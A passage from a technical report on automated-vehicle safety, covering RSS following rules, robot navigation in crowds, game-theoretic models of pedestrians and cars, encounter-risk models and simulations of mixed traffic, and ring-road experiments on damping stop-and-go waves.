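All of this depends on other people staying within "reasonable" limits. Suppose the leader in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. It now stops in 50 metres, and in the worst case the follower has 6 metres too little room to stop and hits it at about 31 km/h. The follower cannot tell how good the leader's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, since a more pessimistic value covers more cases but makes the car drive more cautiously. That division of labour seems right to me, but it makes the central safety question a political choice about a few numbers.

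### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the aim of RSS as guaranteeing that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the weaker aim with the example of a car boxed in on a motorway. It cannot prevent the surrounding cars from hitting it, and it could be sure of never being in that position only by staying parked.

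A car can avoid blame without avoiding collisions, most clearly when it is hit from behind. The environmental studies professor Adam Millard-Ball told TransportXtra that almost all the collisions involving Google's self-driving cars had happened this way, with drivers "surprised" that the car had stopped for a pedestrian. RSS would normally blame the driver behind for following too closely. But if cars that stop unexpectedly are hit more often, their caution contributes to injuries even when the other driver is at fault.

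The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so safely. But the basic following rule covers only the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, and saw that this could conflict with braking for the car ahead. Leaving that duty out keeps the proof simple, but the following rule then doesn't cover a danger that a good driver would check for in the mirror.

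### Comparison with a competent human

Another approach is to ask what a good human driver would have done. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard. Waymo compares its cars with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

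Suppose a car cuts in ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower. A human reference driver who takes 1.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 19 metres to avoid a collision. A machine that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs about 12. If the other car cuts in at 15 metres, the human would crash, but the machine could avoid the collision. If the machine crashed anyway, it would still pass a purely human standard but would violate the fifth rule of RSS.

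The human standard works better in ordinary traffic because it lets a car rely on the same expectations as everyone else. A competent driver doesn't leave a 79-metre gap on a busy motorway. But a model of how quickly someone reacts to a conflict does little to show whether a more considerate driver would have avoided it, so the car's behaviour before a conflict needs a separate test.

### The freezing robot

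RSS assumes limits on what people might do, so it doesn't depend on guessing what they intend. This works well in a lane, where the main threat is the car in front. In a crowd, many people could each move in many directions, and allowing for all those movements can leave an agent nowhere to go.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a usable path typically exists. For example, people spread evenly over a floor at one per two square metres are about 1.4 metres apart. If the robot's forecast of each person's velocity could be wrong by up to 0.6 metres per second in any direction, the circle where that person might be grows in radius by 0.6 metres every second. Neighbouring circles touch after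 1.2 seconds and cover the whole floor after 1.7 seconds, by which time a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second has travelled half a metre.

Better forecasts aren't enough to keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that this can happen even if the robot knows exactly where each person is heading. When people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so it has to go all the way round them. A human would walk straight on, because the others would move aside a little. The robot misses this option because it predicts people's movements as if it weren't there.

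Trautman's remedy is to forecast everybody's path jointly, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate forecast for each person and multiplies these together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair and each moment,

1 − α·exp(−distance / (2h²))

which is close to zero when two paths nearly touch, if α is near 1, and close to one when they are far apart. The setting h controls how much room people keep. The most probable joint outcome is now one in which everyone bends slightly around everyone else, and the robot follows its own part of that outcome.

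In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to cross 6 metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They recorded 488 runs, with the robot controlled either by one of several planners or remotely by a person. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The planner that predicted each person's movement independently was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner. A simpler cooperative planner, which had no information about where people were likely to be heading, was unsafe in 28%.

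The independent planner did badly partly because it kept so far from people that it crept along the walls, where the robot's steering wasn't precise enough to be safe. A fourth planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was always safe by design, but it stopped moving altogether when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

An operator walked within a few metres of the robot during the test, which probably affected the crowd. Every autonomous planner failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre. The robot was also slow enough that people could easily step aside, and relying on pedestrians to do so is much riskier with a car.

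### Planning around how people will respond

A driver joining a dense lane of traffic rarely finds a gap large enough to enter without affecting anyone, so they usually edge over and the driver behind makes room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car should never make others adjust, because it would block traffic in most societies.

In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a planner that takes such reactions into account. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, use it and set out its two parts:

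u_H* = the human action that maximises R_H(x, u_A, u_H)

u_A* = the car's action that maximises R_A(x, u_A, u_H*)

Here x is the traffic situation, u_A and u_H are the actions of the automated car and the human driver, and R_A and R_H score how good the outcome is for each. For every action the car might take, the software works out the driver's best reply and then scores the result. It usually learns R_H from recordings of human driving, by finding the goals that would best explain what the drivers did. The car can then cause reactions on purpose, for example by slowing down in front of an impatient driver so that they change lanes.

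Lazar and colleagues wanted to use this to group automated cars into platoons. Their mathematics suggests that rearranging cars within lanes brings limited gains if a system can already choose which lane each type of vehicle uses. On a three-lane road, rearranging them adds at most 20% to capacity, even if the cars and the short gaps between them take up no space.

This is dangerous because the driver may not respond as predicted. The planner assumes that the human sees what the car does and then picks the best reply, but a driver looking at a phone does neither. Suppose that pushing into a gap saves 10 seconds and a crash is as bad as losing a million seconds. The manoeuvre is then worthwhile only if fewer than one driver in 100,000 fails to make room. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 comparable encounters without a failure. Even a model that predicts typical drivers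 very well provides almost no information about a failure that rare.

The recordings may also mislead because they show traffic without automated cars. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, warn that driver models learned in such traffic may not hold when people meet automated cars. They add that relying on people's willingness to cooperate can compromise safety. Their system learns through trial and error in simulation, and a separate safety component blocks actions that look too risky.

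A car could combine the two approaches in a similar way, by using a model of people to choose a manoeuvre and RSS to make sure it can still back out if they don't cooperate. This would prevent many of the crashes that a wrong model could cause. But people can learn that the car will always back out.

### The crossing game

Millard-Ball models this problem at a pedestrian crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the version below, a player who waits loses 5 seconds, and a crash is as bad as losing a million seconds. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first, then the car's.

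| | Car goes | Car waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian goes | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

Crossing is better for the pedestrian than waiting if the car is going to wait, but much worse if the car is going to go. The two stable outcomes are that the pedestrian goes first or that the car does, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

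Let q be the chance that the car fails to stop for someone who steps out. On average, the pedestrian loses 1,000,000 × q seconds by stepping out and 5 seconds by waiting, so stepping out is better only if q is below 1 in 200,000. If a human driver fails to stop once in 10,000 times, the pedestrian would lose 100 seconds on average by stepping out, and so waits. If an automated car always stops, the pedestrian loses nothing by stepping out. Millard-Ball (2016) writes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has enough distance to brake.

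One such encounter delays the car by only 5 seconds, but delays grow quickly as the street gets busier. Suppose the car needs a 5-second gap between pedestrians, who arrive at random and never wait for it. With one pedestrian every 10 seconds, the average delay is about 1.5 seconds. With one every 2 seconds it is 17 seconds, and with one every second it is well over two minutes. A car that always gives way can therefore be useless in a city centre even if it works well in a suburb.

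*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) extended the game to a series of decisions. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point along a row of squares, and at each turn both choose to move one square or two. Moving slowly loses time, and they crash if they arrive together. The solution works backwards from the crash point, calculating the value of each position from the values of the four positions that could follow. In the best strategies, each party becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but is never certain to.

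They found that if position is the only signal, optimal play for both must include some chance of a collision. If the car were certain to yield at the last moment, the pedestrian would keep going, and the car's earlier signals that it would not yield would have no effect. In the simple game above, the car would need to fail to stop at least once in every 200,000 times a pedestrian stepped out. At that rate, if people still stepped out a million times a day across a city, cars would hit five of them a day.

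No responsible company could program a car to do that. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call it unethical and note that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They suggest replacing the rare crash with a frequent small penalty, such as driving uncomfortably close to someone. In theory this works just as well, because a one-in-two chance of discomfort as bad as losing 10 seconds deters people as much as a 1-in-200,000 chance of a crash.

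*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model with a real automated car. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of the small car. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps from tile to tile. As the model predicts, people became more likely to yield as they got closer to the collision point. In the model's best fit, a "crash", which could include a mere invasion of personal space, was only as bad for them as a 3-second delay.

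If that figure holds up, it counts against the small-penalty idea, because discomfort worth 3 seconds cannot deter someone who saves 5 seconds by stepping out. But it probably reflects the set-up. Everyone knew that an operator could stop the car, and three participants who forced emergency stops said they had been testing the operator. In earlier virtual-reality experiments that Camara and Fox describe, participants behaved as if avoiding a crash were worth almost any delay.

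### Can a car yield safely without being exploited?

One reply is that pedestrians often can't tell which cars are automated. Millard-Ball accepts this and, according to The Drive, says people may therefore wait to make sure a car has seen them. If a share m of cars always stops and human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart faces a risk of (1 − m)/10,000. With the numbers above, stepping out would be worth the risk only when m exceeds 95%. Until then, people's fear of careless human drivers also protects the cautious cars from pedestrians stepping out. This protection disappears if the cars are easy to recognise, as robotaxis with large roof sensors are.

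A company could instead make its cars less predictable, or more assertive, as Waymo has done. This helps only if people believe the car might not stop. If it always stops in the end, pedestrians who encounter it regularly will eventually find out, and in the meantime the car has given up the advantage of being easy to predict.

Legal penalties look more promising. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's scenario in which cities respond with fines, fences and a shift of liability to pedestrians who break the law. If a pedestrian's time is worth $20 an hour, saving 5 seconds is worth about 3 cents, so a $100 fine would cancel out the benefit even if police caught only one offender in 3,600. But fines don't apply where the pedestrian has the right of way, and they are unlikely to influence small children or drunk people. Shifting liability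 for crashes would not directly deter someone who is sure that the car will stop. It would mainly matter to manufacturers, who would face less legal risk if they made their cars yield less.

Clearer signals can solve a different part of the problem. If the car and the pedestrian are both waiting, a light or an early, obvious movement can settle who goes first, which benefits both. Fox and colleagues suggest that other forms of signalling could reduce the chance of a collision. But a sign announcing that the car won't stop has no effect if everyone knows that it will. Signals can also mislead the car. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes a pedestrian who may either cross or merely lurch towards the road and stop short. The pedestrian loses nothing by bluffing if the car brakes for every lurch.

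The game also assumes that pedestrians care only about time and injury. Real pedestrians may let a car through because it has been waiting for a while or because that is the local custom. If they don't do the same for driverless cars, Millard-Ball suggests, people might go back to driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait.

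## Models and simulations of the transition period

Human drivers and automated cars can misread each other only when they meet. These meetings are rare when nearly all vehicles are of one kind and most common in between, which is the basic reason to think the transition period could be the most dangerous phase. It is much less clear how much risk these meetings add, or when total risk would peak.

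### The argument about the peak

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles*, concluded that safety might worsen during the transition, "at least for the conventional vehicles", but left the size of the effect open. Drivers predict what another vehicle will do from the place, the type of vehicle and even the age and gender of its driver. They also make eye contact and act on the response. A driverless car gives no such response and may not behave as people expect. Sivak and Schoettle expected the transition to be long, because the average American car or light truck was 11.4 years old at the time and some people may never want to give up driving.

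Eye contact is probably the weaker part of this argument, because the drivers observed in Leeds, Munich and Athens rarely signalled explicitly to pedestrians. Wrong expectations are harder to dismiss, because people interpret a vehicle's movement according to who they think is driving it.

Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, estimates how the danger changes as automation increases. In his account, human habits still govern the road while automation is below about 30%, and each mishap looks like an isolated bug. Between 30% and 45%, the influence of those habits weakens. The danger is greatest between 45% and 55%, when a driver cannot tell whether the next car will brake for something the driver can't see, continue as a person would, or lurch as its assistance system hands control back. Above 60% or 70%, coordination between machines governs the road instead. Miller counts driver-assistance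 systems in these shares, and much of the danger in his account comes from them, because they return control in the hardest situations to people whose driving skills may have faded. A mixture of ordinary drivers and robotaxis would not have that problem.

Salim Furth replied in 2026, in Market Urbanism's *The 5% problem*, that the peak would be flatter and much earlier. Furth argues that traffic that is 40% automated should feel much like traffic that is 60% automated, so 50% can hardly be a disaster if 25% is fine. Furth expects an early peak because people learn to deal with automated cars, as drivers do with bicycles. Where cyclists are very rare, they can confuse drivers, but most drivers have adjusted by the time cyclists make up about 1% of traffic. The few who haven't adjusted cause the trouble, and they eventually have to learn too as the number of cyclists grows. Furth guesses that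 the worst point might come when 5% of vehicles are automated and 20% of people still don't know how to deal with them, and offers to bet Miller a beer that collisions between people and automated vehicles will peak before 25%.

### A simple encounter model

We developed the model in this subsection for this report to show what each side has to assume.

Suppose that a share p of vehicles is automated and that vehicles meet at random. Then (1 − p)² of encounters are between two human drivers, 2p(1 − p) are between a human and a machine, and p² are between two machines. If a, b and c are the average risks of these encounters, in that order, the average risk per encounter is

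R(p) = (1 − p)²·a + 2p(1 − p)·b + p²·c

At p = 0 the slope of this curve is 2(b − a). Risk therefore rises at first only if a mixed encounter is more dangerous than one between two people. If b is the largest of the three values, the peak comes at

p* = (b − a) / (2b − a − c)

and its height above the starting level is (b − a)² / (2b − a − c).

If a = 1, b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, mixed encounters are 20% riskier than encounters between humans, and encounters between machines are 80% less risky. Risk then peaks at 17% automation, only about 3% above its starting level. It returns to that level at 33% automation and is 10% below it at 50%.

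The peak falls at exactly 50% only if c equals a, meaning that two machines are as dangerous to each other as two people. But Miller expects automated traffic to be safer than today's, which moves the peak below 50%. With c = 0.2 and a constant b, the peak reaches Miller's 45–55% band only if mixed encounters are at least 4.6 times as risky as human ones. At 4.6 times, total risk would peak at 2.6 times its starting level.

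The risk of a mixed encounter may also change as automation spreads. In the table, a = 1 in every row, and c = 0.2 in every row except the last.

| Risk of a mixed encounter (b) | Automation at the peak | Risk at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1.2 | 17% | 1.03 |
| Falls from 1.2 by 0.01 per percentage point, to 0.8 | 7% | 1.01 |
| Rises from 1.2 by 0.005 per percentage point | 30% | 1.08 |
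| Stays at 4.6 | 45% | 2.62 |
| Stays at 1.2, with c = 1 | 50% | 1.10 |

Furth's learning corresponds to the second row, where the peak comes earlier and is barely noticeable. But people may also learn to exploit cars that always give way, as in the crossing game, which would make the peak later and higher. What people learn can also become outdated, as it did when Waymo made its cars more assertive.

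The bet counts only collisions between people and automated vehicles, not total risk. With a constant b, these collisions always peak at 50% automation. They peak there even in the second row of the table, where total risk peaks at 7%, so Furth could be right about total risk and still lose the bet to Miller. If b falls by a constant proportion with each extra percentage point of automation, it has to roughly halve by 25% automation for Furth to win.

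Furth's point that the share of mixed encounters changes little over much of the transition is well supported. The share is 48% at both 40% and 60% automation, and at 25% it is 37.5%, already three quarters of its maximum. The calm that Miller describes below 30% automation is therefore possible only if each mixed encounter is much safer at that stage than it later becomes.

Sivak and Schoettle's claim concerns people in conventional vehicles, and for them the model gives a different result. A human driver's average risk per encounter is (1 − p)·a + p·b, which rises with the share of automated vehicles as long as b is greater than a. Human drivers would therefore face their highest risk when few of them remain, even though the roads would then be safest overall. With the original numbers, their risk is 1.10 at 50% automation and 1.18 at 90%, while the risk for an automated vehicle falls from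 1.2 to 0.3.

These differences affect policy. Miller suggests raising automation in some zones from 30% to 70% within a few years, capping it below 50%, or separating automated vehicles from people. If danger peaks early, a cap of 15% or 20% would hold traffic at its most dangerous mixture. Separation looks more robust because it doesn't depend on knowing where the peak is. With the original numbers, preventing a third of mixed encounters would be enough to remove the initial rise.

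In the game-theoretic model in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), drivers choose how careful to be, and all-automated traffic has a lower crash rate than any mixture. This supports a low c but does not show that the mixture is worse than all-human traffic. A model of pairs also leaves out collective failures, such as many connected cars being disabled at once. When Vivek, Yanni and colleagues simulated this in *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017), traffic flow fell sharply once those cars exceeded 10–20% of vehicles.

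### What the simulations found

Researchers who simulate higher levels of automation usually count conflicts, or near misses where the predicted time to collision falls below a threshold. For a car catching up with the one ahead, the time to collision is the gap between them divided by the difference in their speeds.

Virdi and colleagues (2019), in *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, provide the best-known evidence that roads can become more dangerous partway through the transition. They simulated traffic in the Geelong area of Australia and replaced human drivers with connected automated cars, ten percentage points at a time. Conflicts rose until about 50% automation at intersections with traffic lights and at a diverging diamond, an interchange where traffic briefly crosses to the other side of the road. Conflicts fell throughout at roundabouts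 and at priority intersections, where one road gives way to the other.

According to Brenneis in *AVs*, a summary of the study, one main cause was the "dilemma zone" before a traffic light, where a driver who sees yellow must quickly choose between braking and going through. The automated cars treated yellow as red and stopped, while the simulated human drivers often drove aggressively. This conflict does not arise at a roundabout, which has no yellow light.

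*A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks* (Sadid and Antoniou, 2024) reports a similar pattern for simulated morning traffic in Munich's city centre, with 12 runs for each level of automation. Conflicts rose from 16,455 with no automated cars to 27,661 at 40%, then fell to 12,413 at 100%. A U.S. Department of Transportation summary, *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025), reports the 25% fall at full automation but omits the 68% rise at 40%. A transport planner who read only the summary would think that conflicts fall steadily as automation increases.

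In *Simulation-based impact projection of autonomous vehicle deployment using real traffic flow*, Andreotti, Selpi and Boyraz simulated a day of 2019 traffic on more than 20 kilometres of fast roads around Gothenburg and recorded conflicts for 1% of the vehicles. Conflicts kept rising as the share of automated cars grew, with no peak at an intermediate share. There were 52 with human drivers only and 221 when every car was automated but trucks still had drivers. More than half of the 221 occurred in a single hour of the morning rush.

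| Simulation | Change in conflicts at 20% automation | In the middle | At the highest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geelong, traffic lights | +22% | Peak near 50% | −48% (at 90%) |
| Geelong, diverging diamond | +33% | Peak near 50% | −81% (at 90%) |
| Geelong, roundabout | −62% | Still falling | −98% (at 90%) |
| Geelong, priority intersection | −87% | Still falling | −100% (at 90%) |
| Munich, city centre | +35% | +68% at 40%, +62% at 60% | −25% (at 100%) |
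| Gothenburg, fast roads | +56% | +100% at 50% | +325% (at 100%) |

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Behavioral Analysis and Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, fitted rules for behaviour at traffic lights to recordings of Waymo cars, then simulated cars following those rules around the university campus in Madison, Wisconsin. At high levels of automation, speeds rose by about 80% and conflicts roughly tripled. Using recordings is better than guessing, but rules fitted separately to each manoeuvre are not the software Waymo runs. The 80% rise in speed is also surprisingly large for city streets, and may partly reflect how the team modelled the human drivers.

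Two simulations from 2025 had the opposite result. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), every level of automation had fewer safety violations than the baseline. The count was lowest at 40% automation, 13% below the baseline. That minimum is not reliable, though, because the count at 60% was nearly as low and the counts at 40% varied widely between runs.

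Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted collisions instead of conflicts in a network of 14 intersections. In the baseline network, the share of vehicles that collided fell from 6.9% at 20% automation to 2.8% at 80%. Fan did not run the simulation with human drivers only, so an early peak like the one Furth predicts could lie below the lowest level of automation tested.

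Brenneis notes that the Geelong simulation left out pedestrians and cyclists. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2024) covers them, using recordings from real intersections. The median risk score did not improve at 25% automation but fell by 44% at 100%. The median showed no sign of extra danger before this benefit appeared.

### Gap settings and lane changes

The automated cars in the Geelong simulation followed other vehicles at a distance of 50 centimetres, which is a time gap of 0.03 seconds at 60 km/h. No company could sell a car that followed human drivers so closely. A common threshold for a conflict is a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and a car at that distance reaches it as soon as it goes 1.2 km/h faster than the car ahead.

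The short gaps also prevented conflicts elsewhere, because platoons of automated cars left more room for everyone else. Brenneis suggests that longer gaps might have slowed the overall improvement. However, the total number of vehicles stayed fixed, while on real roads extra space tends to attract more traffic.

Fitting the encounter model to the changes in simulated conflicts at Geelong's traffic lights at 20% and 90% automation gives a b of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.23. With these values, conflicts would peak at 34% automation. In the simulation they kept rising until about 50%, so probably either mixed encounters became riskier as automation spread or the cars did not mix at random.

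In the Munich simulation, the automated cars' settings changed with their share of traffic. Sadid and Antoniou took the settings from earlier work that had optimised them separately for each share. The desired time gap was 0.8 seconds at 20% and 40%, and 1.0 second from 60% upwards. The cars at 60% also accelerated hardest and stopped closest to the vehicle in front. The curve therefore reflects differences in how the automated cars drove as well as in how many there were.

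Their breakdown of conflicts by pair implies that, if vehicles met at random, conflicts per encounter at 40% automation were only 5% above the all-human level between two human drivers, 1.8 times that level between a human driver and a machine, and 2.7 times between two machines. At 100% automation, the rate between two machines was 0.75 times the all-human level. Had machines been as safe with each other at 40% automation as they were at 100%, total conflicts would have risen by about 36% instead of 68%. Nearly half of the increase therefore came from the higher conflict rate between machines, not from people and machines misreading each other.

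In Andreotti and colleagues' simulation of Gothenburg traffic, the safest share of automated cars depended on how eagerly those cars changed lanes to follow their route. At the higher settings, conflicts rose with the share of automated cars. At a middle setting, traffic was safest when 50% of cars were automated, and at the lowest setting, when 80% were. The researchers suggest that cars with identical settings all try to change lanes at the same time and create dense, unsafe patches of traffic. Uniform behaviour can therefore make traffic less safe, even though it makes each car easier to predict.

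Lyu and colleagues warn that if a modeller takes the settings for human drivers from one dataset and those for automated vehicles from another, a difference between the datasets can look like an effect of automation.

### Whether the machines communicate

The Geelong cars were connected, while those in Munich and Gothenburg relied on their own sensors. The Geelong cars used their connections to form platoons and avoid lane changes that would force one another to brake, which may explain part of the difference in results. Sadid and Antoniou also cite a motorway simulation in which connected cars cut travel times significantly once 20% of cars were automated, while unconnected cars did so only at 40%.

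Direct communication between cars cannot explain the early gains in Geelong, though. At 10% automation, conflicts across the whole network fell by 56%, but if the cars mixed at random, only about 1% of encounters would have been between two connected cars. Even if the automated cars had no conflicts at all, the encounter model would predict a fall of only 19%, because 81% of encounters would still be between two human drivers. The simulated human drivers must therefore have had fewer conflicts with each other. Most of the reduction was in conflicts during lane changes and other movements between intersections, which fits Brenneis's explanation that platoons freed up space.

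A small number of automated vehicles can change the traffic that everyone else drives in, for better or worse, as the stability calculations for a single lane also showed. Looking only at pairs of road users can miss this effect.

### Simulated people who never learn

Furth's argument centres on learning, which most of these simulations leave out. Their human drivers follow the same rule at every level of automation. They don't become confused by an unfamiliar car, get used to it or start exploiting its cautious driving. The simulations also leave out drivers suddenly taking back control from an assistance system, which is one of Miller's main concerns. The peaks in Geelong and Munich resemble the one Miller predicts but have different causes.

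The Gothenburg simulation does represent one kind of expectation, which is how hard each driver assumes the car ahead can brake. In traffic that was half automated, conflicts were lowest when human drivers used a value of 4 metres per second squared and automated cars used 6, each matching its own braking. The simulated human drivers therefore underestimated the braking of every automated car they followed, with no apparent harm to safety. The same error might be more dangerous for real drivers, because they can look away at the wrong moment.

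Modellers who want to add adaptation need to distinguish changes in drivers' habits from changes in the traffic around them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in virtual reality with automated trucks making up 20–80% of the surrounding vehicles. As the share of trucks rose, the time people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, but their habits had not changed. They always left more room behind trucks, and they now spent 48% of their following time behind one instead of 8%. Since trucks are large as well as automated, the result may not apply to automated cars.

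Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, used simulator recordings of 160 people to set the rules for human drivers in a motorway simulation. The simulated human drivers followed more closely as automation increased. They changed lanes more often around cautious automated cars, which kept a 3-second gap, and less often around aggressive ones, which kept a 1-second gap. Saljoqi and colleagues call this adaptation, but acknowledge leaving out deliberate changes driven by trust or emotion. Much of the change probably came from the size of the gaps the automated cars left. The effect still matters for safety, because cautious cars may not make traffic calmer if people change lanes more often around them.

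Simulations also tend to use one typical driver, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, differences between people accounted for 52–77% of the variation in the main results. A simulation built on an average driver can leave out the minority Furth worries about, who haven't learned how automated cars behave and may cause a large share of the problems.

### Conflicts standing in for crashes

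The Munich result depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. Sadid and Antoniou first counted every case in which the time to collision fell to 1.5 seconds or less. They then argued that a shorter time is less dangerous when the following car is automated, because machines react faster than people. With the cars' simulated movements unchanged, lowering the threshold for those cases to 1.25 seconds cut the rise in conflicts at 40% automation from 68% to 6%, and lowering it to 0.75 seconds turned the rise into a 9% fall.

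Neither count is obviously right. A machine that reacts quickly needs less time, but only if it has detected the danger, and the human driver following it may not be able to stop as quickly.

One reason researchers often count conflicts instead of crashes is that some simulations use rules for human drivers that are designed to avoid crashes. Sadid and Antoniou describe their rule as "accident-free" because the simulated drivers always try to keep a safe distance. It doesn't represent drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Simulations built on such rules leave out many of the human errors that automation might prevent, so they may understate its benefits. They also leave out the confusion that might make mixed traffic dangerous, so the overall bias could go either way.

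Simulated collision counts can also be unrealistic. In Fan's baseline network at 20% automation, about one vehicle in 15 collided during runs lasting less than 17 minutes, a far higher rate than in real traffic. Chen and colleagues cite a study that fitted four car-following models to individual drivers. In sudden emergencies, where accuracy matters most, all four models underestimated how hard the drivers braked.

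Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024), in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles' Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, tried to put realistic accident rates into a simulator but found little reliable data. They also warn that findings from one road layout may not apply to another, just as the results from Geelong's traffic lights did not apply to its roundabouts. Some of the missing data can be collected while driverless cars are still rare. Whether risk rises at first depends only on whether b is greater than a, and at this stage nearly all of driverless cars' encounters are with people. Their crash records can therefore help to show whether risk rises at first, though not yet where it peaks.

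## Track and road experiments: do automated cars damp or amplify waves?

Heavy traffic sometimes slows to a crawl where there is no accident, junction or merging lane. This happens when drivers reach a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or stopped traffic that travels backwards through a line of vehicles. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues showed that ordinary driving is enough to cause one. About 20 people drove round a circular track, each following the car ahead, and a wave formed even though there was nothing on the track to slow them down.

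Experiments with real cars include the real reactions and delays that simulations have to assume, but they involve few vehicles and unusual conditions.

### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment with one car in which software could control the speed, though a person always steered. The 260-metre circle held 21 or 22 cars, so each had about 12 metres of road, including its own length. A wave appeared in every run, and the team let it continue for at least 45 seconds before trying to remove it.

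A car in a wave speeds up and brakes repeatedly, but it gets no further than a car that drives steadily at the average speed. The first controller, FollowerStopper, therefore held a steady speed chosen by an outside observer. It slowed only when the gap to the car ahead became too short (less than 6 metres if both cars were moving at the same speed). The gap grew when that car sped up and shrank when it braked, so the cars behind experienced much less of the change in speed.

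A second controller needed no observer. It set the target speed to the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and added up to 1 metre per second to close long gaps. In a third run, a trained human driver tried to hold a steady speed by watching the speedometer.

| What controlled the car's speed | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Fuel use | Throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
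| FollowerStopper | −81% | −99% | −43% | +14% |
| Controller using its own average speed | −55% | −74% | −28% | −3% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −76% | −22% | +10% |

When FollowerStopper controlled one car, hard braking across all the cars on the ring fell from 8.6 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre, and their fuel use fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km.

These figures come from the best intervals of each run, so they somewhat overstate how well the method worked. FollowerStopper did best at 7.5 metres per second. When the team returned to that speed later in the same run, the standard deviation of speed was 1.14 metres per second instead of 0.64. That was still about a third of the 3.31 measured during the original wave.

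The waves came back when the single car stopped smoothing them, which is strong evidence that the car caused the improvement. In the trained driver's run, the standard deviation of speed fell from 2.36 to 1.19 metres per second, then rose to 2.25 when the driver went back to closing gaps. A wave also reappeared when the team set FollowerStopper's target speed to 8 metres per second. This was faster than the traffic, so the car kept catching up with the car ahead and had to copy its braking.

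The gain in throughput is less convincing. In the FollowerStopper run, throughput was highest, at 2,133 vehicles per hour, after a person had taken back control of the speed. The drivers may simply have sped up as the run went on.

Damping waves is also easier on a ring than on a motorway, because no one can cut in and the wave meets the same controlled car again and again. The ring resembles an endless road with exactly one controlled car after every 20 or 21 others. But Stern and colleagues made the task harder by telling the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that those drivers wouldn't smooth the waves themselves.

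The trained driver's result suggests that much of the benefit comes from a driving style that people can also learn. Software's advantage is that it can drive this way every day, while a person may get bored.

### Production cruise control

The adaptive cruise control (ACC) in ordinary cars is designed to keep a set gap to the car ahead instead of a steady speed, so it reproduces many of that car's speed changes.

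Gunter and colleagues found that all seven 2018 models were string unstable, using data from more than 1,200 miles of driving. Each car followed a leader that changed speed in set steps. The researchers fitted the car-following model, including its sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. The stability condition with delay requires a score of at least 2, and the 14 sets of fitted values score between about −0.3 and 0.55, so slightly better tuning would not have made these cars stable.

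They also tested a line of seven identical cars, all at the shortest setting, behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and by the last car the 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph, an increase of about 23% per car. The last car dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC could operate, and the system handed control back to the driver. A driver who hadn't been paying attention would have had to take over just as the traffic was slowing sharply.

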